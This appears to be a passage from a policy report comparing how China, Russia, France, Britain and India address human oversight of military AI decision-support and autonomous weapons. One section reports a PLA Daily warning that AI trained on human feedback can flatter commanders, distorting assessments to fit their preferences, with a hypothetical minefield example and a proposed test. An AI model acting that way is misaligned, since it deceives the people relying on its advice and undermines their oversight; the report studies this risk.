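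Allies also have to agree on which rules to write. Oktenli (2026) points out in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that two NATO members may operate the same autonomous system with different national thresholds for using lethal force. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before they field the system together. The software could then apply the stricter threshold, and the allies would discover their disagreement before an attack.

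The version of SYNTHComm that Annett and Giordano published in April 2026 included mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. The May article doesn't mention these checkpoints and puts much more weight on governance inside the software. The April version is better, because a checkpoint gives a particular person the job of noticing problems. But the threshold is itself a rule that someone sets in advance. If a checkpoint applies only when the software predicts more than five civilian deaths, and it predicts none at the sports hall, nobody will look unless someone also reviews a random sample of cases below the threshold.

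## China: many statements of principle, and the question of technical detail

China's armed forces regularly promise that commanders, not machines, will make the decisions in war, and researchers have started to count these promises. It is harder to find out whether Chinese authors also work on what a commander would need to keep the promise, such as enough time to check the software's recommendation and independent evidence to check it against. Foreign researchers have studied Chinese newspapers, technical journals and procurement documents, but mostly to answer other questions.

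The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which comprises all of China's main armed services, has made AI central to its modernisation, so there is plenty to read. It calls this stage intelligentization, which overlaps with the earlier stages of mechanisation (modern weapons) and informatization (networks and data).

### Counting the promise

The largest count covers PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The figures below come from the about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control, and the percentages are calculated from Lim's counts.

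| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Link AI to command | Not given | Not given | Roughly threefold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Assertions as a share of all AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The share rose, but not by much. At the 2025 rate, the newspaper would have printed 59 such articles in 2018 instead of 45. Part of the rise reflects a change of subject, because articles linking AI to command, which give a writer reason to mention the commander's authority, roughly tripled. Among them, the promise became only slightly more common, if at all. The other 94% of articles do not necessarily avoid the issue, since a writer has no need to discuss who approves a strike in an article about maintaining drones.

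Lim identified articles by searching for keywords and nearby phrases, and nobody sorted them by hand. An article counted if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The counts therefore show how often such statements appear, but they don't measure how much technical detail accompanies them, such as how long the commander has to decide.

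PLA Daily publishes only what the military authorises, so its articles don't show what officers believe. Lim therefore treats them as evidence of the military's official position. Since 2018, that position has consistently been that AI may process information and generate options, but only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war.

This is the argument from responsibility, which Western officers use too, and it may be one reason the promise comes with so few numbers. A signature is enough to make someone answerable for a strike, so nobody has to ask how many errors that person catches unless approval is also meant to catch them.

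### What the other studies looked for

Engineers are more likely to discuss approval screens and error rates in journals or contracts than in a newspaper. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing it. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), uses more than 9,000 documents in which the PLA asked companies for AI-related products. Both studies are from Georgetown's CSET.

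*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 journal articles and press pieces. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025), examines all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023.

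| Study | Material | Findings on the human role | Did it look for the human role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles, 2023 | Calls for a human in the loop, and forecasts that AI will dominate decisions | Partly, as one of AI's limits |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles, 2020–2022 | Worries about explaining and controlling AI | No |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, 2024 to mid-2025 | Training of users, display of options, accountability | Partly, among other challenges |
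| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 procurement documents, 2023–2024 | Software meant to make up for weak officers | No |

Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for AI or machine learning together with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". (The appendix prints the Chinese word for deterrence where "nuclear weapons" should be, probably just a typing error.) An article about how a headquarters checks its software's recommendations could easily contain none of these terms. The study also deliberately leaves out the articles' discussion of operational concepts and the workforce, where the human role would be most likely to come up.

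Some technical issues did come up. Bresnick's table of concerns about trustworthy AI gives eight examples about explainability, more than for any other problem. Several authors feared that people would not trust recommendations they couldn't understand. The opposite danger, automation bias, gets a single sentence. Some authors also wanted standards for testing teams of people and machines, similar to those NATO's researchers later tried to write.

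The RAND study has a different limitation. Its researchers sometimes worked from abstracts or summaries because many of the journals did not offer full texts online. The abstract of an article on planning artillery fire normally describes the algorithm and its performance, but not the screen on which an officer approves the plan. Judging by their titles, most of the 16 journals cover computing, automatic control, electronic warfare or missiles, and none specialises in human factors, the field in which NATO's group studied human control.

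The procurement documents could be the most revealing source, because a buyer has to specify what it wants. Some are very precise. One set of requirements for face-recognition cameras included an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97% accuracy when a face is turned 60 degrees to the side. A buyer could specify just as precisely how quickly an operator must be able to reject a target, or how the screen should show the system's uncertainty.

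Probasco and colleagues don't report any such requirement, but they also don't report looking for one. They were cataloguing what the PLA wants AI to do, from finding submarines to forecasting unrest. Other researchers can't easily search the documents for such a requirement, because the documents have since disappeared from the internet and the study doesn't identify them individually due to their sensitivity.

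Their findings do make the question more pressing. They conclude that the PLA sees decision support software partly as a way to compensate for officers whose judgement it doesn't trust. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. An officer who needs the software to judge a situation is also badly placed to notice when its output is wrong.

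### Chinese authors on the person at the screen

Several Chinese authors go beyond general statements of principle. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that because an AI model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and set up clear lines of accountability. Other articles in the RAND review examine how software should present options, and propose adapting its recommendations to the kind of user, the stage of the decision and the degree of uncertainty. One 2025 paper describes an interpretable method for predicting how a wargame will develop, so that people can do more than accept or reject the prediction.

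Some Chinese sources also discuss how people go wrong when using AI. Articles in the military press warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the sources and explanations the software selects. Academics worry that AI will make mistakes no human would make, and that users will miss them because they are hard to imagine. This is a good argument against relying on experience alone, since a veteran analyst who knows how a tired colleague misreads a photograph may have no idea how a neural network does.

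In June 2026 PLA Daily published a warning about AI that flatters its users. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article blames how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. A model may learn to give answers people like, even when those answers are wrong. In a headquarters, that could lead it to distort an assessment to support a choice the commander has already made, and to ignore the alternatives.

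Suppose a commander who prefers to land troops on the northern of two beaches asks the software to compare them, and the software understates the danger of a minefield in the north. The commander reads the comparison, sees that it supports the original plan, and approves the landing with more confidence. The commander took time and care, but the supposedly independent advice only reflected the commander's own preference. A developer could test for this by requesting the same comparison with and without the commander's preference in the question, and measuring how often the answer changes. Liu's account does not mention such a test.

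A real decision needs understanding, information, authority and time, and most of this work concerns the first two. Training courses and explainable software improve understanding, and better displays improve information. The promise itself is emphatic about authority. The writers covered in these studies mostly discuss time as something to save so as to act before the enemy does, and the studies report no Chinese estimate of how many minutes a commander needs to check a recommendation.

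The training proposals are fairly concrete. They include a standard set of AI courses, a library of example cases of people and machines working together, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects that use AI. These should help officers operate the software, but the aircraft-identification experiment gave less reason to expect that a little training would help them catch its mistakes.

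### From approving each action to supervising

The PLA's promise does not necessarily mean that a person will approve every strike. Lim notes that PLA Daily uses the same three categories as Western writers (in, on and out of the loop) and describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene. Those commanders are on the loop, so "final authority" in the newspaper can mean either that a commander must approve an attack or that a commander may stop it.

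Some of the articles Takagi read go further and predict three phases. In the first, AI will help commanders by, for example, finding similar battles in history. In the second, it will write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, it will run the entire process from planning to combat and "dominate battlefield decisionmaking". One argument for this was that language models already outscored most people on the American bar exam, so they might come to surpass most commanders. Exam results are weak evidence of that, because exam questions have known answers and nobody is trying to deceive the candidate.

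Other articles from the same year say that people will remain the rulers of the battlefield for the foreseeable future, and at least one calls for a human in the loop because AI has no ethics or empathy. Takagi's reading is hard to reconcile with Lim's statement that the idea of AI replacing commanders receives almost no support in the newspaper. They may differ because Lim looked at how articles allocate command authority, and an article that forecasts faster and better AI planning may never mention authority. An author can also hold both views, with AI making nearly all the choices and a commander still formally responsible for them.

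The Japanese study *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers complementing each other in command. The phrase doesn't specify whether the officer or the AI decides when they disagree.

A January 2025 article by two members of an air defence brigade shows how little might remain for a person to do. It compares targeting with dispatching orders. Headquarters issues a live list of targets, and the software works out which weapons could hit each one, assigns the strikes and coordinates them, "autonomously closing the kill chain". A commander might still approve the list, but in this description the software then chooses the weapons, which affects how many bystanders a strike is likely to kill.

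Drone swarms make it even harder to approve individual actions. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. If each drone needed approval once and each approval took ten seconds, the operator would need over half an hour. An operator of 200 armed drones could realistically approve a mission, an area or a group of targets, but not each attack.

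By contrast, Xi Jinping, China's leader, has joined President Biden in promising human control of nuclear weapons, and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of using AI with them in some detail. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) summarises Chinese analysts' fears that AI will shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, produce wrong assessments from poor data, and leave each side unable to predict how the other's software will behave.

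The same survey lists shorter decision time among the benefits of AI for the PLA in general. The two views are compatible, because hesitation in a tank battle may lose a battalion, but the losses from haste in a nuclear crisis may be far greater. Still, Chinese analysts do understand how time pressure affects human judgement, though they apply the point mainly to nuclear war.

### The test of an AI staff officer

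In April 2026 news sites began reporting that a team from NUDT had tested an AI "staff officer" in a simulated landing on a defended beach. The software reads and combines incoming battlefield reports and stores earlier information. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a summary on the aggregator site 1001rss, describes it as an agent that sits beside a battalion commander.

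CW Pakistan gives the fullest account of the experiment. The team compared the software with five military experts who had done research on amphibious warfare and had served for 12 years on average. As troops and armour pushed inland, the software helped the command team act 43% faster than before. When jamming disrupted communications, it could still recall important data.

The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI itself made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders, whereas the first account describes people working with the tool. The percentage is also ambiguous, because "43% faster" could mean that a ten-minute decision now takes 5.7 minutes or 7. With only five experts, one slow participant could also change the average considerably.

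According to The Defense Post, the software was over 90% accurate in identifying relevant information. The remaining few per cent matter most for human oversight, because a commander might not notice if the software left out one relevant report in twelve. The accounts include no mention of planted errors, no count of rejected recommendations and no measure of how well the experts checked the output. The scientific paper behind the accounts might contain such measurements, but the reported results concern speed and accuracy.

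The jamming result raises a similar problem. Software with a good memory is useful when communications fail, but its stored information may be out of date. An enemy gun that was behind a hill 20 minutes ago may have moved, which would make the software's record of it as misleading as the one for the Minab school. A test of oversight would include some outdated records and note whether anyone asked how old they were.

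News reports about Chinese military AI also need some caution because most readers know the research only through them. The reports on the staff officer appear to go back to the South China Morning Post. *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, published in the China newsletter Pekingnology, compares an earlier article from the same newspaper with the academic paper it described. The newspaper had reported that a military AI was questioning commercial chatbots with no human involved, which the newsletter calls a complete misrepresentation of a vague and confusing paper. That doesn't make the later report wrong, but the phrase "outsmarts everyone" comes from a headline, not from a research finding.

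In an older project, scientists at the PLA's Joint Operations College built a "virtual commander" and gave it supreme command in large computer wargames. According to Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, it is confined to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The ban evidently permits research on what AI commanders could do.

### Five conditions for an unacceptable weapon

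In diplomacy, China has offered something more specific than the promise of human control. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. As Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains, a weapon is unacceptable if it has all five of these traits:

1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, and people cannot intervene.
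3. Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

A weapon is unacceptable under this definition only if it has all five traits, which is one of 32 possible combinations (some of them unrealistic). Consider an imaginary drone that nobody can recall, that attacks any vehicle it detects, and that runs the same fixed software from launch to impact. It has the first four traits but does not evolve, so the definition does not class it as unacceptable. Using the drone that way would still be illegal, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, but the definition was supposed to add something to existing law and in this case it does not.

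China's definition covers almost no weapons, but a definition that required only one of the traits would cover too many, because every missile is lethal. A workable definition stricter than China's might reject any lethal weapon that also has one of the other four traits. That would rule out many existing weapons, including most homing missiles, because they cannot be called back after launch. The drafters would therefore need exceptions that China's narrower definition does not.

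Under the working paper, weapons that fall outside the definition may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always remain under human control (quoted in Su and Yuan, 2023, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*). It calls for "appropriate" human involvement, much as American policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement. The Lieber Institute's article concludes that this fits a person who supervises better than one who must approve each target. An air defence system in automatic mode would easily meet this requirement.

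China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed work towards an agreement, with 156 votes in favour. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. China's position lets it endorse human control without restricting the systems it is developing, and the American position isn't much more demanding. The definition also covers only weapons, so it excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, however little the officer checks.

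### What PLA Daily cannot print

Lim's most original finding is that one argument never appears. Since 2018, PLA Daily has published about 340 articles linking AI to training data and data quality. The yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are quite technical, warning that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets, or that a system trained on too narrow a set of cases may score well in tests but perform badly in battle.

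Terms for false or concealed reporting also appear in 50 to 70 of the newspaper's articles a year, and at the end of 2025 new disciplinary rules warned against "fabricated training results". But in 57,000 articles Lim found none that discusses what happens to military AI when frightened officers falsify the reports it learns from.

Chinese officers have reason to be frightened. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top officers with substantial operational experience. Of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remains, and he made his career in discipline inspection. A commander who has watched superiors disappear may well report that a half-ready brigade is ready. Software that uses readiness reports, supply figures or personnel records would then recommend plans for a stronger army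 than the one that exists. Systems that rely mainly on radar or sonar would be much less affected.

Lim considers two explanations for the silence. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's purges, or they may not have seen it. Published sources can't settle which is true, but Lim's argument depends only on the first. If officers can't name a problem in the army's own press, they can't debate it there or develop doctrine to deal with it.

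The purges could also weaken the human check directly, although Lim does not discuss this. If the leadership bought the software because it distrusted its officers, an officer who rejected the software's plan might look incompetent or worse, so approving even a bad plan would be safer. An article measuring how often officers dared to reject a plan would be at least as hard to publish as one about falsified data.

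### Why the detail looks thin

Censorship can't fully explain why this technical work is missing. Estimating how long a battalion staff needs to check a target list doesn't require criticising Xi or the party, and PLA authors already discuss weak officers, poor data and unreliable algorithms in print. Censorship better explains the lack of work on refusal and false reporting than the lack of work on displays, workload or review time.

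Secrecy probably explains more of the missing technical detail. Wang and colleagues, who found little on escalation or on AI escaping human control, suggest that researchers may discuss sensitive subjects in classified or internal journals. Approval procedures are an obvious candidate, since an enemy could exploit knowing how long Chinese commanders take to approve a strike. The Pentagon doesn't publish its procedures either. But the PLA has openly advertised for deepfake systems and satellite-tracking software, so its secrecy is uneven, and the lack of public material on a subject is a poor guide to how sensitive the PLA considers it.

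PLA Daily's articles on training data show that it has room for technical subjects when its editors want them, so genre doesn't fully explain why a newspaper would state a principle without technical detail. Articles in technical journals aren't always detailed either. Su and Yuan quote two such articles on AI in fire control that contain little more than the claim that AI will make combat aircraft more intelligent and automated and improve their hit rate.

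Lack of interest would be the most important explanation, and there is some evidence for it. Most of the research in the RAND review is about strengthening weapons, linking them together and speeding up the kill chain. Researchers who want to shorten a decision have little incentive to study how much checking it needs. The DASH results showed the same emphasis among American experimenters. Yet the Chinese work on training, interpretable predictions and the display of options is also research on the human role, though it rarely produces a number.

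A good part of the apparent gap may come from the foreign studies' methods. Bresnick searched for keywords about weapons and deterrence, the RAND team sometimes had only abstracts, and Lim counted assertions. Yuan cites two recent Chinese articles that sound directly relevant, one on AI in the OODA loop and one on AI in military decision-making. The first appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, which is not among RAND's 16 journals.

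These foreign reviews of Chinese military writing found many promises of human authority, some work on helping users understand AI, and almost nothing that measures how well commanders check it. This doesn't show that Chinese journals lack such measurements. Finding out would require searching those journals for human factors terms, such as workload, trust in automation, supervisory control and response time, and then reading the articles in full. None of the reviews reports doing this.

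## Russia, France, Britain and India: what their published debates contain

In 2023 the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European security research group, commissioned annotated bibliographies on how Chinese, Russian, French and British authors write about AI and nuclear command. They are a useful baseline for Russia, France and Britain, but the project did not include India. The bibliographies are now three years old and deal mainly with nuclear weapons, so they might omit work on conventional forces, such as an engineer's paper on how an artillery headquarters checks its target list.

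### Russia: two groups of authors

The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) draws on military journals for most of its material on early warning, the command of nuclear forces and support functions, and on international relations journals for most of its material on strategic stability and arms control. The two expert communities "only occasionally overlap". Military authors concentrate on equipment and procedure, while international relations scholars treat the same problems as diplomatic and political.

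This division is awkward for anyone interested in human control. A diplomat may propose a treaty that requires an operator to confirm a missile track without knowing whether that takes ten seconds or ten minutes. A radar engineer who knows how long it takes may have no reason to ask whether a treaty should require it.

The two groups also lack shared terms, which complicates discussion within Russia and with other countries. Russian writers distinguish *avtomatizatsiya*, which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous systems, from *intellektualizatsiya*, the addition of machine learning. A promise about "automated" systems may therefore not cover the software that most worries a foreign negotiator. The ELN paper suggests adding AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms already shared by the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

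Russian engineers have an official vocabulary for automated command systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a set of state military standards for these systems, including their terminology. The problem may be that diplomats and scholars don't use this vocabulary.

A text quoted in *Russian thinking on AI integration* describes an early-warning system that detected a launch, after which staff analysed the missile's parameters and made "the final decision on the validity of the launch". This gives people a role in assessing the warning, as Petrov had, and so goes further than a promise about the order to fire. According to *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023), the defence ministry treated a human in the loop as a guiding approach to research and development. But Saltini's synthesis of the country studies for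 the ELN found that open Russian discussion of command and control functions was "very limited".

CSIS gives a more recent account, based on official military journals and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels. The journals describe AI that forecasts losses and the pace of an advance and drafts courses of action for both sides, while the commander decides. Russian specialists rate their image and signal recognition at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but their text analysis at 1 to 3. Software that would give written advice was still experimental, which may partly explain why they write little about checking such advice.

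Software at the front is more advanced. In the Glaz/Groza system, a drone operator places a crosshair on an object and clicks once. The software extracts the coordinates and calculates how to aim the gun, and a fire direction officer sends the result to the crew. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes. At least two people are in the loop, but the officer's data consist of range, deflection and elevation, which do not help distinguish an ammunition truck from an ambulance.

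The defence ministry has also started to collect drone video, strike results and performance records for each pilot, linked to personal identification numbers. It could use these data to count how often operators misidentify targets. CSIS lists their uses as analysing operations, evaluating training and developing AI models.

### An article that comes close to the human role

Technical writing can propose automating people's work without examining the human role, as Kuklin (2025) does in *Analysis of Reconnaissance Information About Enemy Objects Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Kuklin works at a Russian artillery academy and published the article in the journal of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Kuklin claims that strike planners leave out up to 40% of important mobile targets because reports about them are too incomplete to establish what they are. Staff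 officers traditionally classify such targets by expert judgement, and only people group single vehicles into larger formations. Kuklin proposes to automate both tasks.

The classification method starts with targets whose type is already certain, and staff renew this training set about once a month. An algorithm then looks for the features that best separate one type from another. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

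H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the relative frequency of each characteristic. The algorithm keeps adding features until the information gain reaches at least 70%, and a second algorithm uses no more than five features to classify new targets. For grouping, Kuklin chooses a method that finds dense clusters of any shape, because troops do not deploy in circles.

If a 70% gain means removing 70% of the uncertainty, it could still leave errors for a person to catch. With two equally common types of target, such as missile launchers and lorries, the entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.3 bits, which corresponds to misclassifying about one target in 19.

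Kuklin says that the likely priority targets need further reconnaissance, which could be a real check. But the article reports no error rate for the method and doesn't discuss how an officer would notice a wrong classification or how long that would take.

Other Russian writing from 2025 is further from the subject. The abstract of Zatsarinny's *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* lists problems of adoption, American policy and specialist training, but not human control. Kovalev's *Внедрение автономных цифровых платформ в военной сфере* ("The introduction of autonomous digital platforms in the military sphere"), published in a management journal, discusses social and institutional change. Kovalev works at a civilian academy of public administration, so some of the Russian debate takes place outside both communities the ELN describes.

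### France: detailed doctrine and a reluctant nuclear debate

In *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Fayet (2023) describes a "scarce" literature made up mainly of official strategies and speeches, think-tank studies, and essays that officers wrote during advanced military education. No official document dealt directly with AI in nuclear command, and only a few of the studies did.

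Fayet gives several reasons for the lack of debate. The community of experts is small, many of its members thought AI too immature for serious study, and officials felt that discussing it would compromise the "purity" of nuclear deterrence. As a result, people avoided the subject of AI in nuclear command, either because they thought it too dangerous to discuss or because they found it so unthinkable that they saw no need to.

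France also has less reason to worry about some of the risks. Its nuclear posture relies on retaliation, and it has no early-warning system of its own, so it has no direct equivalent of the bunker where Petrov worked.

French doctrine on ordinary command describes the human role in some detail. In the official texts that Fayet summarises, software gives the commander a ranked list of options, and the commander stays "in the loop" at the decision points. The texts warn that operators may lose their critical sense and that one AI system may pass an unchecked error to another. They also call for the armed forces to keep a minimum ability to operate without AI.

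French doctrine also requires that users remain able to criticise what the AI proposes, and that developers verify this ability during design and again in training. This is nearly an engineering requirement, but a technical publication would also specify how to verify the ability, such as which errors to show users and how many they must catch. The texts also require critical examination of the AI's options only "as long as the pace of operations allows", which excuses staff from it when time is shortest.

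Fayet's bibliography shows that the nuclear debate was thin in 2023. Its three categories do not include engineering or human factors journals, so it does not show whether French engineers had worked out how to test a user's judgement. It also predates the French work of 2025 and 2026. The argument that AI is too immature to study has become much weaker since then, and is no longer a good enough reason for officials to stay silent.

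Several of the bibliographies' authors spoke at a panel in Vienna in March 2024. According to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Fayet reported growing French interest in AI and nuclear weapons, including a conference on how AI could improve detection and risk assessment, but still saw a divide between the government and outside experts.

### Britain: technical work in the open, nuclear work behind closed doors

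British authors had published much more on military AI by 2023, but relatively little of it concerned nuclear decisions. *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023) draws on official policy papers, academic and think-tank research, and parliamentary work. In June 2023, for instance, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems heard from specialists on nuclear command.

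Britain's main official texts are the Defence AI Strategy and a policy paper on safe and responsible use, both from June 2022. The strategy warns that new technologies will probably "compress decision times dramatically" and "tax the limits of human understanding". Human approval easily becomes a formality under those conditions. Yet Saltini found that the official documents named risks without analysing them thoroughly and gave more attention to the benefits. Independent experts went into more detail, but a small group of them dominated the nuclear discussion.

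Britain's technical publications go beyond its doctrine. Boardman and McNeish's paper on NATO's draft requirements, for example, came from the government laboratory Dstl. The paper is too recent for Saltini's 2023 bibliography, so anyone who relied on it alone would miss one of the clearest British technical treatments of the subject.

The British government still says little publicly about AI in nuclear command. In February 2025 Lord West, a member of the House of Lords, asked what work was under way in this area and whether the government had commissioned research on high-risk uses. The defence minister Lord Coaker answered that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) records him explaining that the government does not discuss "detailed nuclear command and control matters". UK Defence Journal reports that he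 also confirmed AI research was continuing.

*Waltzing into uncertainty*, a more recent academic article, still describes AI in nuclear deterrence as relatively neglected. That may well be right, but academic authors often call their subject neglected because it is a good reason to publish, so such remarks are weaker evidence than a count.

### India: a clear statement in Geneva and little else to compare

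India told the Geneva talks in 2025 that human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons are essential, as Saalman reports.

In India, official papers on military AI mostly concern border surveillance, terrorism and drones. A 2022 report from the Department of Defence Production covers many uses, from cybersecurity to the analysis of human behaviour, but never uses the word "nuclear". The government's clearest description of its nuclear command dates from 2003. It gives a council chaired by the prime minister the sole power to authorise nuclear use, but it is too old to cover modern AI.

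Saalman finds that academics and retired officers lead the discussion of AI in Indian nuclear systems. The retired officers recommend human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures, and the academics mostly study escalation. These are reasonable subjects, but they don't help a designer decide what an operator should see on the screen.

Very little is available on how India's military and engineering journals treat the human role in command. Saalman uses technical, media and industry reports to identify AI functions in Indian systems, such as voice recognition and threat-pattern evaluation, but does not review research on operators. Without such a review, nobody can say whether the journals support India's position in Geneva, ignore it or go well beyond it. The review should be easier to conduct for India than for Russia or China because Indian officers and engineers publish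 a great deal in English.

### How to infer a gap from a small literature

A researcher who wants to show that technical writing is missing needs a question they can answer by searching, such as how many articles in Russian military and engineering journals in 2025 specify or measure the work of a person who checks an AI system's output. "Does Russia take human control seriously?" is too vague to answer this way.

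A search has to use each country's own terms. Kuklin's article refers to the officials of command bodies and never uses the phrase "human in the loop", so a search for a translation of that phrase would miss it. A Russian search should also include "engineering psychology" and "the person making the decision", a French search should include *facteurs humains*, and a British search "human factors integration".

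The researcher then has to separate mentions of the human role from technical treatments of it. A mention merely assigns the decision to a person, as in Kuklin's remark that only people group targets. A technical treatment includes something that a test could contradict, such as a minimum review time, a detection rate for errors, or a claim that one screen design works better than another. Boardman and McNeish's draft requirements qualify as a technical treatment because they specify what to measure, but they are incomplete because they leave the values blank.

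Counts also need a baseline, because a small country will publish little on almost everything. The obvious one is the number of articles in the same journals that measure an AI system's speed or accuracy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a large country's journals contain 200 such articles on military AI and four that examine human checking in technical terms. That ratio of 50 to one would be good evidence of an imbalance.

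Suppose a smaller country has 50 such articles, and none treats human checking. If its writers were as interested in the subject as those in the large country, each article would have a 0.8% chance of treating it, and the chance of finding none in 50 would be 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67%. Finding none would therefore provide almost no evidence about the smaller country's priorities. A researcher would have to read about 300 randomly chosen articles without finding one that treats the subject to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 does.

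Classified work is harder to allow for, but a researcher can check what the same government lets its experts publish on comparable subjects. Kuklin published a method for picking out artillery targets, which seems at least as sensitive as a study of how officers check them. If a proper search found no studies of how officers check targets, secrecy would therefore be a weaker explanation for their absence. The British government openly refuses to discuss details of nuclear command, so one would expect no publications there whether or not the work exists.

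The table applies this test to the four countries.

| Country | Mentions of the human role | Technical treatment | Has a survey looked for such treatment? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Military journals and official policy | None in the surveys or in Kuklin's article | No | A gap is plausible but unproven |
| France | Official doctrine | Partial: developers must verify that users can criticise the AI | No, Fayet's categories omit engineering journals | Thin nuclear debate in 2023; engineering work unknown |
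| Britain | Official policy, Parliament and academics | Yes: Dstl's draft requirements | No, Saltini concentrated on policy and nuclear risk | Technical work exists, but its extent is unknown |
| India | Statement in Geneva, retired officers | None identified | No | Too little evidence to judge |

The claim that technical writing is scarce is therefore best supported for public discussion of nuclear command in France and Russia. Applied to all military command, the claim is wrong for Britain if it means that no such writing exists, and nobody has properly tested it for the other three countries. Russia comes closest to supporting this broader claim, because its engineers publish detailed work on the automation itself, but a handful of articles are too few to show how often Russian authors study the people who use it.

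### Why a gap would matter

Without published methods, armed forces have no common way to test whether people can catch an AI system's mistakes. One force might plant errors in an exercise while another asks its officers whether they feel in control, and both could report success. At the Vienna panel, Fei Su of the research institute SIPRI said that governments also have no benchmarks for how much AI is acceptable in nuclear command, or for which developments a rival would see as escalatory.

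The public also cannot check what a government claims. Lord Coaker's answer to Lord West may be accurate, but it gave Parliament no way to check whether the people who brief the prime minister can recognise a false warning. The government could publish the standard it expects those people to meet while keeping the details of its systems secret.

This is also a problem in international talks, because states can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. Saltini found that the five nuclear powers in the ELN project all accept the principle of keeping humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlap. Suppose two governments agree to keep a human in the loop of early warning. One takes this to mean that an officer examines the radar data separately, and the other that an officer forwards the software's assessment. Both could honestly say they were keeping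 the agreement, and each might wrongly expect the other to catch a false alarm.

Experts can discuss human oversight in specific terms when they have a concrete case. The ELN ran two tabletop exercises with participants from all five countries. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, though younger participants tended to trust the AI more. Participants also stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not depend on the same AI data. Saltini recommends that unofficial talks address practical ways to assure human oversight while governments discuss the general commitment.

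The number of articles a country produces is a poor measure of how well its officers check AI, because a force can be good at something without publishing anything about it. An air defence unit may train its crews on false alarms every week and have good reason to keep their response times secret from an enemy. Publishing does not guarantee good practice either. Americans have published many of the studies of automation bias and human control, but American commanders still approved the strike on the school in Minab.

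But secret good practice does not help a parliament that must approve the software, an ally that must rely on it, or a rival trying to judge whether a warning officer will question a false alarm. A force could meet most of these needs by publishing its test methods and keeping its results secret. It could describe how examiners plant errors in an exercise, what kinds of errors they use and what counts as a pass, without revealing any crew's score or response time.
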